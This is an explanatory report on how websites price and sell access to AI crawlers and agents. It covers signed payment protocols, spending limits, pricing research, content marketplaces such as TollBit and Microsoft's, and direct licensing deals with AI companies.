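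To buy an article, a bot first gets a voucher from a settlement service. It then sends a request with its purpose in an `Access-Intent` header and the voucher in an `Access-Payment` header. The bot signs both headers and the path, and the signature is valid for at most five minutes. The server records the request's nonce so nobody can reuse the request. An early version of Chowdhury's program looked up the bot's key first, so two identical requests could both succeed if they arrived during the lookup. The program now records the nonce before doing anything slow.

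The server's responses are more specific than Pay Per Crawl's. It sends a 401 for a bad, expired or reused signature, a 402 when payment is missing, and a 403 when the terms forbid the request. If the request passes these checks, the server sends the page with a signed receipt that records the operator, the purpose, the path, the time and the version of the terms.

The server also adds the receipt to a log in which each entry depends on the one before, so changing an old entry invalidates every later entry. A dishonest site could still rebuild the whole log. A buyer can guard against that by keeping its own receipts and a copy of the log's latest fingerprint.

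According to Chowdhury, the server can make sure before delivery that the request came from the named operator, nobody has altered the stated purpose, the terms allow that purpose and the voucher is unspent. After delivery, the site can only compare the operator's conduct with its declaration and withdraw access if they don't match. The contract has to cover whether a company trains a model on pages it obtained lawfully.

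The checks cost little computing time. Chowdhury measured the delay that each kind of request added on one processor core:

| Request | Result | Added time |
|---|---|---|
| Signed, identity check only | Page | 0.20 ms |
| Signed search crawler | Page and receipt | 0.34 ms |
| Agent with a reader's permission | Page and receipt | 0.49 ms |
| The same agent on a charged path, with a voucher | Page and receipt | 0.65 ms |
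| The same agent on a charged path, without payment | 402 | 0.37 ms |
| Forged signature | 401 | 0.21 ms |

Refusing a bot takes less work than serving one, which limits the harm an attacker can do by sending a flood of bad requests. At full load, the core handled 15,900 requests a second without any checks and about 1,400 paid requests a second, which is still enough for most sites.

These times can't be compared with the several seconds that AWS reports, because Chowdhury ran the bot and the server on the same machine, without encryption, and the bot had its voucher before timing began. Buying the voucher might take much longer. Pages with receipts also have to bypass shared caches so that one operator doesn't get another's receipt, which means the site's server has to answer every paid request.

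terms.txt frees a site from depending on a CDN, but someone still has to run the settlement service and persuade both publishers and AI companies to use it. Chowdhury leaves that open. The paper suggests that a large publisher try the system for a year, and says that if crawlers behave no differently by then, the idea has failed.

### A penny a page

A site owner has shown that an AI agent can complete an x402 purchase on its own. In *I Made My Website Charge AI Agents A Penny Per Page*, Mohanadasan (2026) describes building a page that charges agents before they read it. The demonstration site, *Pay per crawl, live*, explains the system to human visitors and sends agents a 402 response with a price of $0.01. According to Blanco, Mohanadasan wrote about 300 lines of code for it and added a public page that lists the payments.

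On 15 September 2026 the site took five payments. One came from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, which was running on Mohanadasan's computer with a wallet Mohanadasan had set up. It requested the article, read the price, signed the transfer and received the text. The buyer's wallet held none of the currency needed for the blockchain's transfer fees, but the payments went through because the facilitator covered those fees.

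All five payments came from Mohanadasan's own agents and used test tokens with no value. The trial shows that the software works from end to end, including a receipt that anyone can look up, but not whether an AI company would pay for the article. *I Made My Website Charge AI Crawlers with HTTP 402*, by bykamo, gives less encouraging evidence on that point, reporting five payments from 5,811 crawler visits in 30 days.

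### Spending limits, refunds and tax

Mohanadasan's buyer could spend at most five cents on one page and 25 cents in a day. If a page cost more than five cents, the buyer refused before signing anything. An agent without such limits might pay whatever a site charged. The daily limit matters too, because a site could split an article into ten paid pages and keep the price of each one low.

Cloudflare plans to build similar controls into its own wallets. In *Announcing Cloudflare Wallets*, Papper describes an account wallet for a person or company and virtual wallets for its agents. The owner can give each agent an allowance, a list of approved sellers and a maximum payment. If an agent reaches its limit, a person can review the spending and add money. An agent can optionally show sellers a readable name under cloudflare.pay that links it to its owner's account.

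With Pay Per Crawl, a bot uses its headers to limit the price it will pay for each page. Mistakes are also easier to correct because Cloudflare bills daily and can remove a wrong charge before it takes any money. Nobody can reverse an x402 payment, so a refund depends on the seller, which can send money back to the wallet address in its log. AWS's *Payment networks and settlement* states that Amazon is not in the flow of funds, so a buyer can't expect a refund from it. A buyer won't pursue a one-cent refund, but a fault that affects 100,000 one-cent purchases costs the buyer $1,000.

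Tax is also simpler when another company makes the sale. In Pay Per Crawl, Cloudflare would normally have to charge any sales tax because it is the merchant of record. The publisher then has one business partner and one stream of income to declare. In x402, the publisher sells directly to each buyer. Sales taxes often depend on where the buyer is and whether it is a business, and a wallet address shows neither. AWS reports the country a request came from, but a French company's bot may run on a rented machine in Virginia. VAR/LOG/CZ expects stablecoins to cause legal and accounting complications for many firms.

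### What a site can use now

| System | Who can use it | How the site gets its money | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay Per Crawl | Sites on Cloudflare, by application | Cloudflare pays it | Closed beta |
| AWS AI traffic monetization | Sites on CloudFront, Amazon's CDN | USDC to its wallet | Launched in June 2026 |
| Monetization Gateway | US sellers and buyers that Cloudflare accepts | USDC to its wallet | Closed beta since 30 September 2026 |
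| x402 with the site's own code | Any site that can run the software | Usually stablecoins to its wallet | Available |
| terms.txt | Any site that can run the prototype | Through a settlement service that someone has yet to provide | Prototype published in September 2026 |

Pay Per Crawl has been in beta since July 2025. Sellers on the Monetization Gateway need a Cloudflare account more than 60 days old and a domain that has used Cloudflare's network for at least 30 days. *Cloudflare just announced a tool that lets businesses charge AI agents* (Grigera Naón, 2026) reports that Cloudflare plans to make the gateway widely available by early 2027. Cloudflare had not announced its own fee by October. When it announced its wallets in August, customers could reserve a name but not yet hold or spend money.

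For a publisher that already uses CloudFront and is willing to accept stablecoins, AWS offers the easiest way to start charging now. At the June launch, AWS (2026) said payouts through Stripe and support for the Machine Payments Protocol were coming soon. A publisher with a programmer can instead follow Cloudflare's *Charge for HTTP content*, which provides a template for running x402 without joining the gateway's beta.

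A newspaper may find that none of these options fully suits it. According to VAR/LOG/CZ, Cloudflare intends the gateway mainly for data services and software tools, where each request is a separate use. Cloudflare now directs publishers to Pay Per Use for articles that an AI company fetches once and uses many times.

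## Setting a price

A site owner who can collect payment still has to decide how much to charge. The owner doesn't know what a page is worth to a crawler's operator, and the operator has no reason to reveal it. The owner learns only whether the bot pays the asking price.

### One price or two

N(p) is the number of requests from bots whose operators value the page at p or more. At price p, the site earns p × N(p), so its owner wants the price that makes this product largest. A higher price earns more per sale but loses some sales.

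A hypothetical site receives 100,000 bot requests a month. Training crawlers make 90,000 of them, and their operators would pay up to $0.001 per request. AI agents make the other 10,000, and their operators would pay up to $0.01 per request.

| Price | Training fetches sold | Agent fetches sold | Income |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.001 for everyone | 90,000 | 10,000 | $100 |
| $0.005 for everyone | 0 | 10,000 | $50 |
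| $0.01 for everyone | 0 | 10,000 | $100 |
| $0.001 for training, $0.01 for agents | 90,000 | 10,000 | $190 |

A site owner who charged $0.001 one month and $0.01 the next would earn the same both times and might conclude that the price hardly matters. The owner would find the missing $90 only by sorting the refusals by bot, which would show that all the training crawlers leave at $0.01 while the agents all pay.

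To collect that $90, the site has to know who is requesting each page and why. A bot's name is often enough, but a mixed-purpose crawler could be fetching for either reason. An agent's operator could also pass off its fetches as training and save $0.009 on each one. If a share s of the agents' fetches get the lower price, the site earns $190 − $90s. That is $145 if half of them do and $100 if they all do, the same as with one price.

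The formula assumes that a sale costs the site nothing. But if an AI answer replaces a reader's visit, the site loses advertising income, and the price should cover that loss. Chan (2026), in *AI and the Collapse of the www*, argues that AI companies give too little weight to whether publishers can afford to keep producing content, and proposes royalties that replace the lost visitor revenue. If 100 answers replace five visits worth two cents each, the site loses ten cents, or $0.001 per answer. The site should refuse an operator that offers less, provided that refusing brings the readers back. They may instead get the same answer from another publisher's page.

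Payment systems differ in how many prices they allow. On Pay Per Crawl, every crawler that a site charges pays the same price, according to Cloudflare's *Pay Per Crawl FAQ*. But the site can now vary the price by content. Cloudflare's *Pay Per Crawl (Private beta)* (2025) announced custom prices and free pages on 10 December 2025. The same update required bots to sign the price they offer. The launch version did not require this.

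AWS lets a site set prices by path, type of bot or level of verification. The site chooses a base price and a multiplier for each rule, so a base of $0.001 and a multiplier of ten for agents would produce the two prices in the example. AWS suggests low prices for verified search crawlers that send readers, standard prices for known agents, and either premium prices or a block for training crawlers. This is the reverse of the example, where training crawlers pay least. AWS's suggestion reflects what the site gains or loses from each fetch, while the example considers only what the buyer would pay, and a site needs to consider both.

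### Learning prices from sales and refusals

Most sites have articles of very different value and no list of which are which. Archer, Ghili and Haghpanah (2026), in *Pay-Per-Crawl Pricing for AI*, describe a program called the LM Tree that looks for groups of articles worth pricing separately. The three Yale researchers start it with a few broad categories, and in each one it repeats three steps:

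1. Price exploration. The program offers articles at several prices, spaced by equal ratios, and records how often bots buy. It multiplies each price by its purchase rate and keeps the price with the best result.
2. Feature discovery. It makes one pile of articles that sold in the upper half of the price range and another of articles that sold in the lower half. A language model reads samples from both and proposes a difference between them, such as whether they mention a certain kind of product. A language model then labels every article in the group accordingly.
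3. Split validation. The program divides the group by label and explores prices afresh in each part. If the best prices differ, it keeps the split and may divide each part again. If they are the same, it discards the split.

Once the program has finished, setting the price for a request only requires looking up the article's labels.

The researchers tested the program on 8,939 articles from HardwareLuxx, a German technology publisher, using 7,210 for training and 1,729 for testing. HardwareLuxx was not charging crawlers, so the researchers had no sales data and created nine simulated queries for each article, 80,451 in all. They assumed that an article was worth $0.004 for each view it had received from AI crawlers, with a little random variation. A review with 15 views, the median for reviews, was worth about six cents. The simulated buyer paid whenever the price was no higher than the article's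 value, and the program's only feedback was whether the buyer paid.

| Method | Prices chosen | Test revenue |
|---|---|---|
| One price | $0.055 | $160 |
| Two categories | News $0.028, reviews $0.263 | $179 |
| Eight categories | All news $0.028, hardware reviews $0.263, other reviews $0.030 to $0.045 | $189 |
| LM Tree | News $0.023 if about products worth $1,000 or more, otherwise $0.019; reviews $0.148 if they mention high-end graphics cards, otherwise $0.081 | $264 |

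Pricing articles with the tree brought in 65 percent more than charging a single price and 40 percent more than pricing by the publisher's own eight categories. A seller that knew every article's value could have earned about $550, if the test articles had the same average number of views as the whole set. The tree's prices therefore brought in just under half of that, and the single price less than a third.

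No crawler bought anything in this study. The researchers chose the figure of $0.004 so that the median article would be worth two cents. The dollar amounts are therefore not estimates of what HardwareLuxx could earn. The percentages depend less on that choice, but they also depend on the assumption that the pages crawlers visit most are worth the most to them.

That assumption is doubtful for a site that charges by the fetch. If crawlers visit one page ten times as often as another, the first page already earns ten times as much at the same price. The simulation, however, gives both pages nine queries and makes each fetch of the popular page worth ten times as much. Crawler views also include many repeat visits to pages that haven't changed. If operators value most fetches about equally, a single price would do nearly as well as the tree.

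The prices in the table suggest that the two-category method missed better prices. It set $0.263 for all reviews, at which a review sells only if it had about 66 views or more. The tree splits reviews into two groups priced at $0.148 and $0.081, and the best single price for all reviews should normally lie between the best prices for the two groups. Both of the tree's news prices are also below the category price. The tree could find better prices because it searches again after every split, so some of its advantage probably comes from the extra searching and not from reading the articles. Giving the two-category method a second search would show how much.

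A real site would also have far fewer buyers, and they might behave strategically. PetalBot, Huawei's crawler, made two thirds of the 702,020 requests that five named AI crawlers sent HardwareLuxx in 30 days. An operator that large could refuse high prices until the program learned to offer low ones. Many sites would not have enough sales to run the program. The tree learned from 64,890 simulated queries, whereas the small site owner mentioned earlier reported five payments in a month.

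The study's traffic data are real and can inform the choice between pricing by bot and pricing by content. GPTBot, which gathers training data for OpenAI, sent 85 percent of its requests to short news items. OAI-SearchBot, also from OpenAI, sent 73 percent to long reviews. A site on Pay Per Crawl could try to charge search crawlers more by raising the price of reviews. But GPTBot made four times as many requests overall, so it fetched about 25,000 reviews, compared with OAI-SearchBot's 31,000, and the higher price would apply to both.

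### Substitutes, copies and free sites

An operator won't pay a site more than it would cost to get the same information elsewhere, and news is often available elsewhere. In *Paying for Information, Not for Clicks*, Mobius, Braghieri and colleagues (2026) split articles about the conflict between Iran and the United States into separate facts and comments, and matched these across publishers. They then examined which items were cited in AI answers to 1,974 search queries from 28 June 2026.

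| Item cited in an answer | Average number of publishers | Share with only one publisher |
|---|---|---|
| News fact | 35.1 | 10.5% |
| Commentary | 5.6 | 49.3% |
| All | 22.4 | 27.2% |

The researchers chose a heavily covered story to measure duplication, and a report on a town council would have fewer competing reports. But they counted only publishers whose pages the search engine returned, so the true numbers for this story are higher.

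If two sites carry the same fact and an AI company needs it only once, each can win the sale by charging slightly less than the other. The price then falls towards the cost of answering the request, which is close to zero. A single free site has the same effect immediately. If one of 35 publishers carrying a fact doesn't charge for it, because it wants to be cited or hasn't set a price yet, the other 34 make no sale.

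A site is in a better position if the AI company picks its pages before seeing the prices. Among the pages retrieved for any one query, 86 percent of the cited items appeared at only one publisher, so an agent that has already settled on those pages would lose information by skipping one. If the agent compares prices first, it can choose from dozens of pages.

Ray Chaudhury, Garg and colleagues (2026) prove in *Equilibrium Pricing in Oligopolistic Data Markets* that competing data sellers may never reach a stable price when buyers have fixed budgets. A small case of their model has two archives and eleven AI companies. Ten companies have $1 each and value the large archive ten times as highly as the small one. The eleventh has $10 and wants only the large archive. Companies can buy part of an archive.

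1. The large archive costs $10 and the small one just under $1. The ten companies get slightly better value from the small archive, which earns nearly $10.
2. The large archive cuts its price to just under ten times the small one's. All eleven companies now prefer it, so it earns nearly $20 and the small archive earns nothing.
3. The small archive cuts its price to win the ten companies back, the large one cuts again, and so on.
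4. When the large archive's price has fallen to about $5, it can earn more by returning to $10 and selling mainly to the company that wants nothing else. The small archive then raises its price to just under $1, and the cycle restarts.

In the most unstable case the researchers found, one of the two sellers could always raise its revenue by more than 36 percent by changing its price, whatever the two prices were. Prices can therefore cycle, but they settled in every run of the researchers' simulated market, in which news agencies sold data to firms predicting share prices. The model assumes that each archive adds new information. Undercutting should be more severe where archives repeat each other, as news sites do.

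An AI company's own stored copy is a substitute too. If last week's copy of a page is still good enough for 95 of every 100 answers, a new fetch adds value only to the other five. The first fetch could be worth much more, because it supports every answer until the copy goes out of date. If a copy will support 1,000 answers worth $0.0001 each, the company could pay up to ten cents for it. But Pay Per Crawl charges the same for first and repeat fetches, so a price that suits new buyers will deter those who already hold a copy.

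The operator can also pay a scraping service to take the page. TollBit's *The Data Acquisition Stack Scraping Your Site* (2026) reports that advanced services charge up to $22.50 per 1,000 pages, or 2.25 cents a page. That is a rough ceiling on what a site can charge for pages these services can reach, although the operator may pay somewhat more for the site's more reliable access and lower legal risk. TollBit sells paid access on behalf of publishers, so it gains if scraping looks expensive.

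An AI company can get some material without publishers. *Data Sharing with a Generative AI Competitor* (2025) models a company that can either buy content or hire experts to produce new data. Experts could write programming exercises or explain a medical condition, but they couldn't replace a reporter's account of yesterday's court hearing.

### Fresh and exclusive pages

Publishers can charge more for a story that has just appeared because nobody else has a copy yet. *Towards an Agent-First Web* (2026) proposes that publishers set a price per million tokens, the fragments of text AI companies already use to measure usage, and charge more for breaking news than for archived articles. A site on AWS could do something similar by publishing new stories under a higher-priced path and later moving them to a cheaper one. The advantage may not last long, though. Mobius and colleagues cite earlier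 research that found copies of online news appear almost instantly.

A site paid by use could be rewarded for publishing a story first, even after others have copied it. Mobius and colleagues compared rules for dividing a fixed sum among the publishers behind an answer. If a fact is worth $0.001 and 35 publishers carry it, an equal split gives each about $0.00003, while a first-publication rule gives the whole $0.001 to the one that published it first. Established outlets with large newsrooms received 42 percent of the money under the equal split and 46 to 50 percent under the first-publication rule. One broadcaster's share rose from 0.62 to 4.70 percent.

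The first-publication rule has two serious drawbacks. It paid nothing to 35 percent of the publishers that had contributed to an answer, who would therefore have little reason to join the scheme. It also relies on publication times, and only a third of the established outlets' pages carried an exact one. A specialised information site rose from 95th place to fourth, which the researchers attribute to its timestamps rather than its reporting. If real money depended on the rule, publishers would be tempted to backdate their articles.

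A publisher can charge more for material while no one else offers it. In a bargaining simulation in *Multi-Party Data Pricing for Complex Data Trading Markets* (2025), a seller with the only data of one kind could raise its reserve price, the lowest price it would accept. By this measure, a newspaper should be able to charge more for its columns than for its report of an event that everyone covered, since half of the cited commentary had only one publisher. Original product tests and a site's own data should also sell for more for the same reason.

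However, publishers can manipulate a formula that pays for exclusivity. Mobius and colleagues tested a third rule, which pays publishers according to how much the answer depends on them, and sole suppliers of a cited item collected 66 percent of the money. The researchers advise against using this rule because a publisher could profit by wording a common fact so oddly that software fails to match it with other versions. *Do Data Valuations Make Good Data Prices?* (2025) finds a related problem in standard formulas for measuring how much a dataset improves a model. When buyers use the scores directly as prices, sellers gain by misreporting their costs.

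### One strong buyer, many sellers

A page can be valuable to an AI company and still sell cheaply if the seller has no other customer. *Market Design for AI* (Dai, Farboodi and colleagues, 2026) models a single AI company that sets the prices it pays for training content. Suppose a creator's work overlaps with nobody else's and each unit of quality is worth $1 to the company. The creator will supply 100 units at $1 each, 50 units at 50 cents, and so on in proportion. The company makes no profit at $1 and the most profit, $25, at 50 cents. It therefore pays half of what the work is worth and gets half the amount that would be best for society.

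The shortfall is smaller for creators whose work resembles everyone else's. In a large market of similar creators, they supply about 79 percent of the ideal amount. Dai and colleagues call this difference the "originality penalty". The penalty is measured against what would be best for society, so it does not mean that imitators earn more than original writers. The model has only one buyer. Several AI companies now compete, which should push payments up, at least for content that more than one of them wants.

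Publishers could respond by selling together. *When Search Eats the Web* (2026) points out that one publisher's departure barely changes the AI's answers, so a lone publisher's threat to leave is weak. A collective withdrawal would make the answers worse. If 35 publishers carry a fact, the AI company loses it only when all 35 withdraw, so the group can charge for something that no member could sell alone. The group has to include nearly every publisher that has the fact, which should be easier for commentary than for widely reported news.

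Dai and colleagues also favour joint selling through an intermediary that bargains for all creators and pays the most original ones according to their contribution. They assume that the intermediary knows everyone's costs and acts in its members' interests, so their result is a best case. Competition law is a more immediate obstacle. *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration* (2025) warns that joint bargaining may look anticompetitive and that publishers may hesitate to organise for fear of the consequences. It recommends that regulators state that such ventures are lawful.

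### Prices on record

Public figures show what sellers may ask and what a few large publishers have agreed, but not what crawlers usually pay for a page. Rijo notes that Cloudflare has not named the crawlers that pay through it. Large deals don't show a price per page either, because the buyer often pays a lump sum for everything. *A Sustainable AI Economy Needs Data Deals That Work for Generators* (2026) reviewed 73 data deals and found only six that mentioned sharing revenue with contributors.

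| What the figure covers | Amount | Date | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest price on Pay Per Crawl | $0.001 a page | November 2026 | Rijo |
| Lowest price on AWS, paid to the site's own wallet | 0.001 USDC a request | Service launched 15 June 2026 | AWS |
| Lowest price on AWS, paid through a connected account | 0.01 USDC a request | As above | AWS |
| Advanced scraping services | Up to $0.0225 a page | April 2026 | TollBit |
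| OpenAI's contract with News Corp | More than $250 million over five years | Reported November 2026 | Rijo |
| Google's contract with Reddit | $60 million | Reported February 2024 | Archer and colleagues |

*Crawl pages*, Cloudflare's guide for crawler operators, uses a one-cent charge as an example, not as a going rate.

At the minimum price of $0.001 per fetch, most sites would earn little. HardwareLuxx's 702,020 monthly requests would bring in $702 a month before Cloudflare's share, or $233 without PetalBot, if every crawler paid and none cut back. On the same assumptions, the BBC would earn between $3.65 million and $36.5 million a year at the crawling volumes it reported to the IETF. News Corp's contract averages at least $50 million a year, equal to 50 billion fetches at the minimum price. A contract can include rights that a fetch doesn't, so the comparison doesn't prove that the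 minimum is too low.

Brookings' *Same gatekeepers, new tollbooths in the AI content licensing market* (2026) warns that the price precedents publishers are setting now will be hard to change. The risk is greater for multi-year contracts than for per-page prices, which a publisher can change in its site's settings. A publisher that charges by the page can therefore experiment with prices above the minimum. If every bot pays the $0.001 minimum, the publisher learns only that its price isn't too high. If a bot refuses one cent and later pays half a cent for a similar page, the publisher has a much better idea of what that page is worth to the bot's operator.

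## Selling through a marketplace or a direct deal

A site that has set a price still needs a buyer. Semafor's *Cloudflare puts prices on AI scraping* (2026) describes Cloudflare's system, which matches sites' prices with crawlers' bids, as a two-sided marketplace. But a system like this only quotes a price to bots that visit the site. It doesn't look for AI companies that might want the articles, arrange contracts with them or combine small sites into a package worth buying.

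A site can sell crawler access through a marketplace, which Prebid's *What this task force is trying to solve* defines as a service that "owns publisher relationships, pricing, and billing". The site can also negotiate directly with an AI company, as the largest publishers do.

### What a marketplace adds

More than 7,000 sites have installed TollBit's technology, by the company's own count in Pachal (2026), *AI answers run on a library nobody is paying for*. TollBit's documentation shows how a newspaper would sell an article there:

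1. The newspaper adds a record to its DNS settings to prove that it owns news.example. It also creates a subdomain for AI visitors, tollbit.news.example.
2. An administrator accepts a standard licence and sets a rate.
3. An AI company sends TollBit a list of articles that its own search has found. TollBit replies with the licence and price for each one it can sell.
4. The company's bot requests an article from the subdomain, with a signed token that names the page, the licence and the quoted price.
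5. TollBit checks the token, sends the text and records the sale.
6. At the start of the next month, TollBit pays the newspaper for all its sales.

An AI company needs only one account to buy from every site on a marketplace. Seven thousand sites and ten AI companies would need 70,000 contracts to deal directly with each other, but only 7,010 if each signs with the same marketplace.

TollBit offers two standard licences, each with its own rate per 1,000 pages. According to TollBit's *Create and Activate Rates*, one lets the buyer use an article once in a summary or citation, and the other lets the buyer display the full text once. Neither allows training, so a site that wants to sell training rights has to negotiate its own terms.

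A marketplace can also keep a site from selling content it doesn't own. A newspaper may own its reports but not the agency photographs beside them, or may print Associated Press stories that it has no right to resell. TollBit can withhold pages that carry a certain tag and remove images or readers' comments from the pages it does sell. It can also hold back a scoop for 24 hours, or start it at a high price that falls as the news ages.

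Some buyers answer from stored copies of articles instead of fetching them each time. TollBit lets AI companies crawl its versions of sites for free to build an index, and lets buyers that use stored copies report their uses in batches. The site then relies on the buyer's count, as it does under Cloudflare's Pay Per Use.

TollBit requires each site to send it a log of all visits, by people as well as bots, in return for its services. Since late 2025, logs from new publishers have included IP addresses, so a site should check that its privacy policy allows this. TollBit can use the logs to see when a reader clicks through from an AI answer, then reduce or cancel the AI company's charge for that article. This gives the AI company a reason to send readers, and the site gets a visit in place of some or all of the fee.

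### Microsoft, TollBit and Amazon

Microsoft built its Publisher Content Marketplace around an existing buyer, its own Copilot assistant. In February, Microsoft's *Building Toward a Sustainable Content Economy for the Agentic Web* (2026) announced that it had designed the marketplace with the Associated Press, Condé Nast, People Inc. and other large US publishers, and that Yahoo was joining as a buyer. By April, Microsoft was talking to other AI companies, according to Axios' *Microsoft wants to build the infrastructure behind the AI internet* (2026).

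| | Microsoft's marketplace | TollBit | Direct contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who buys | Copilot first, then Yahoo | AI companies and developers with an account | One AI company |
| Who may sell | Publishers of any size, in principle; the pilot began with large ones | Any site that proves it owns its domain | Mostly the largest publishers |
| Who sets the price | Microsoft and each publisher, in the pilot | The site | The two sides together |
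| What triggers payment | "Demonstrated value", which Microsoft is still working out | A page fetched, or a use that the buyer reports | Usually the contract itself |
| Fee | A low technology fee and no cut of sales | A small percentage on top of the buyer's bill | None |
| What the seller sees | Reports on usage | The time, page, licence, price and bot for each sale | Whatever the contract provides |

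Publishers have less control over price on Microsoft's marketplace than on TollBit, though Microsoft says they define their own licensing and usage terms. In Digiday's *Nikhil Kolar, vp Microsoft AI scales its ‘click-to-sign’ publisher AI content marketplace*, Kolar said a sports score might be worth little, while a buyer might pay much more for a source it can't replace, such as one that helps a user with an important decision. Somebody has to judge which pages are irreplaceable, and Microsoft has most of the evidence. Kolar said Copilot's sessions were markedly more successful with premium content than without it. A publisher negotiating with Microsoft has good reason to ask for the figures behind that claim, because they bear on what its articles are worth.

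Amazon reportedly planned a content marketplace but does not appear to have opened one. In February 2026, Publishers Weekly relayed a report by The Information that Amazon would announce the marketplace that week. According to PYMNTS's *Amazon Considers AI Content Marketplace for Publishers*, Amazon Web Services (AWS) had shown publishers slides that listed the marketplace beside Bedrock, AWS's service for building AI applications. In a story carried by LexisNexis, Amazon said it had "nothing specific" to share. The system that AWS added to its firewall in June lets sites charge crawlers for access but doesn't find buyers for their content.

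Two smaller firms, ProRata and Dappier, also act as intermediaries between publishers and AI products. ProRata started in 2024, promising to give publishers half the revenue from its own answer engine, split according to how much each contributed. Search Engine World's *Microsoft is preparing to launch a Publisher Content Marketplace (PCM)* lists it with TollBit among the companies that tried usage-based payment before Microsoft. Dappier sells AI developers access to publishers' content. Rijo notes that one of its staff co-wrote the Prebid guide to payment models, so that guide comes partly from a company with a product to sell. There is little public evidence of what either firm pays a typical site.

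### Contracts with a single AI company

OpenAI's contract with News Corp, reported at more than $250 million over five years, is the best-known direct deal. With no intermediary, the publisher keeps the whole fee. Axios reports that AI companies typically pay upfront for the right to use articles in live answers, so the publisher also knows its income in advance.

People Inc., which owns *People* magazine and Investopedia, has sold its content both through a direct deal and through a marketplace. Its chief executive, Neil Vogel, called the OpenAI deal "all you can eat" and the Microsoft one "a la carte", and was happy with either, according to Digiday's *People Inc. strikes Microsoft AI licensing deal* (2025).

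Suppose an AI company offers a publisher either $120,000 a year for unlimited use or $5 per 1,000 uses, an example rate from TollBit's documentation. The lump sum pays more unless the company uses the publisher's articles over 24 million times a year. The company can estimate its usage from its own records, while the publisher can only guess, so a lump sum that looks generous may mean the company expects to use the articles far more often. A publisher could ask for a minimum payment plus a charge for each use above an agreed limit.

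New direct deals seem to be getting rarer, though the evidence here is two people's impressions rather than a count of contracts. Pachal quotes a publishing executive who said in London that talks with AI companies had all but stopped. Pachal also quotes Katya Gorchinskaya, a media consultant who considers the market for deals with model makers effectively closed.

AI companies have one reason to wait before paying publishers, which is that a court might soon rule that they can use the content for free. Pachal (2026), in *Publishers finally have AI buyers but no say in the price*, describes the New York Times's lawsuit against OpenAI and Microsoft, in which the US Department of Justice has argued that training on publishers' content is fair use, meaning that copyright law allows it without permission. The department was less definite about AI answers, conceding that output that reconstructs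 an original work might not be fair use. Publishers may therefore find it easier to sell the use of articles in answers than in training.

### Why small sites rarely get a contract

A direct deal costs roughly as much to negotiate for a small site as for a large one. Kolar says publishers and AI companies sometimes negotiated for months. If lawyers and staff time cost $10,000 per contract, the expense would be negligible for News Corp. But five contracts would cost HardwareLuxx, the German technology site, $50,000, or nearly six years of the income it would earn at Pay Per Crawl's lowest price (about $702 a month).

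The AI company has similar costs and less to gain, because it can usually find a small site's information elsewhere. Pachal cites Brian Morrissey, who writes the media newsletter The Rebooting, as saying this is why AI companies have shown so little interest in building a market. A large publisher can also afford to sue, which gives an AI company another reason to settle with it.

Standard contracts remove most of the work of bargaining. Microsoft negotiated one by one with the publishers in its pilot but wants later ones to accept a common contract with a click. It has used this approach before with MSN, its news portal, which now carries 18,000 brands. TollBit also uses standard licences, because it considers individual negotiation impossible for most of its publishers. But a common contract doesn't make a small site's pages harder to replace, so it may increase sales without raising prices.

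A publisher with a direct deal can still use a marketplace to deliver the articles. TollBit lets the publisher upload the contract and set that buyer's price to zero, so the system counts the buyer's fetches without charging for them. When the deal comes up for renewal, the publisher has usage records from someone other than the buyer. Microsoft plans a similar service.

### A marketplace run by a buyer

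Copilot gives Microsoft's marketplace a customer from the start, which is Microsoft's largest advantage but also the main reason for a publisher to be careful. Microsoft designs the standard contract, runs the experiments that determine what content is worth and reports the usage, yet it saves money on Copilot whenever the price of content falls. It could also learn which articles rival AI companies buy and how much they pay.

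Tim Frank, the Microsoft vice-president in charge of AI monetization, told Axios that the company has no conflicting interests as a platform. Publishers cannot yet check this. Microsoft could reassure them by letting an outside auditor examine Copilot's usage counts and by not telling the Copilot team what other buyers purchase. Amazon would face the same conflict if it opened a marketplace, because it has also bought content from publishers.

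A marketplace with one main buyer also limits what publishers can earn. Search Engine World notes that far fewer people use Copilot than ChatGPT, so payments may stay small until usage grows. Kolar expects each new buyer to change the marketplace's balance, and plans to alternate between adding publishers and adding buyers.

TollBit doesn't run a chatbot, so it avoids the conflict, but it has to persuade other companies to buy. It has plenty of sellers and bot traffic. Akamai, a CDN that sends bots it detects to TollBit's paywall, says the paywall already receives about 450 million redirected bots a quarter, a figure that counts arrivals rather than sales. Prebid's task force gives Particle, Brightwave, Inline and Machina.gg as examples of AI products that need licensed content, none of which is a leading chatbot.

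### Resellers that already have the buyers

Companies such as Exa, Parallel and Tavily crawl the web and sell the text to AI developers, investment firms, advertising agencies and publishers. "They do not create things, they resell things," Jonathan Roberts of People Inc. told Pachal. Pachal cites an estimate that this business is worth about $1 billion a year and says very little of the money reaches the publishers of that text.

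The prices of scraping services limit what a marketplace can charge. Exa sells the full text of 1,000 pages for $1, compared with $5 in TollBit's documentation and $20 in one of TollBit's sample replies to a buyer. TollBit reports that the most advanced scraping services charge $22.50, so a marketplace can charge much more for a page behind strong defences than for one that an ordinary crawler can reach. A buyer that pays $5 for text it could get from Exa is therefore paying $4 for permission to use it. Whether the permission is worth $4 depends largely on how likely the buyer thinks a lawsuit is.

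At least one reseller has started to pay its sources. Fortune (2026) reported in May that Parallel would pay publishers when AI agents use their work. Parallel's first partners include *The Atlantic*, the financial data company PitchBook, several independent newsletter writers and *Fortune* itself, which therefore has an interest in the scheme's success. Parallel says more than 100,000 developers use its tools, so a small publisher might find more customers there than at a marketplace that began by signing up sites, although Parallel, like Microsoft, would rather pay less for content.

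### Fees that nobody publishes

TollBit tells sites that they keep their full rate because the buyer pays the fee. TollBit's *Pricing* describes the fee as a small percentage of each transaction but gives no figure. The fee still limits what a site can charge. For example, if an AI company will spend at most one cent on an article and the marketplace adds 10 percent, the site can charge no more than 0.91 cents. It would receive almost the same amount, 0.90 cents, if the marketplace instead deducted 10 percent from a one-cent price.

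Microsoft hasn't published the size of its technology fee either. A fixed fee would be trivial for a large publisher, but if sellers had to pay it, even $100 a month would take a seventh of HardwareLuxx's $702. Cloudflare doesn't disclose its share either, so a site has to try each sales channel and compare what it receives to find out which pays best.

Creative Commons' *Pay to Crawl Issue Brief* (2025) notes that payment systems differ in how open and standardised they are and how well they work together. These differences make it harder for a site to try several marketplaces. A site on two marketplaces has to keep its rates and licences consistent across both, or buyers will use the cheaper one. A common standard could reduce this work. PPC Land describes one proposal, IAB Tech Lab's LLM Ingest API, in which an AI company sends a user's question to a publisher and gets content back at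 a price agreed beforehand or set by bidding. If every publisher and marketplace accepted requests in this form, a site could switch marketplaces without losing its buyers.

### Many small sales or one blanket licence

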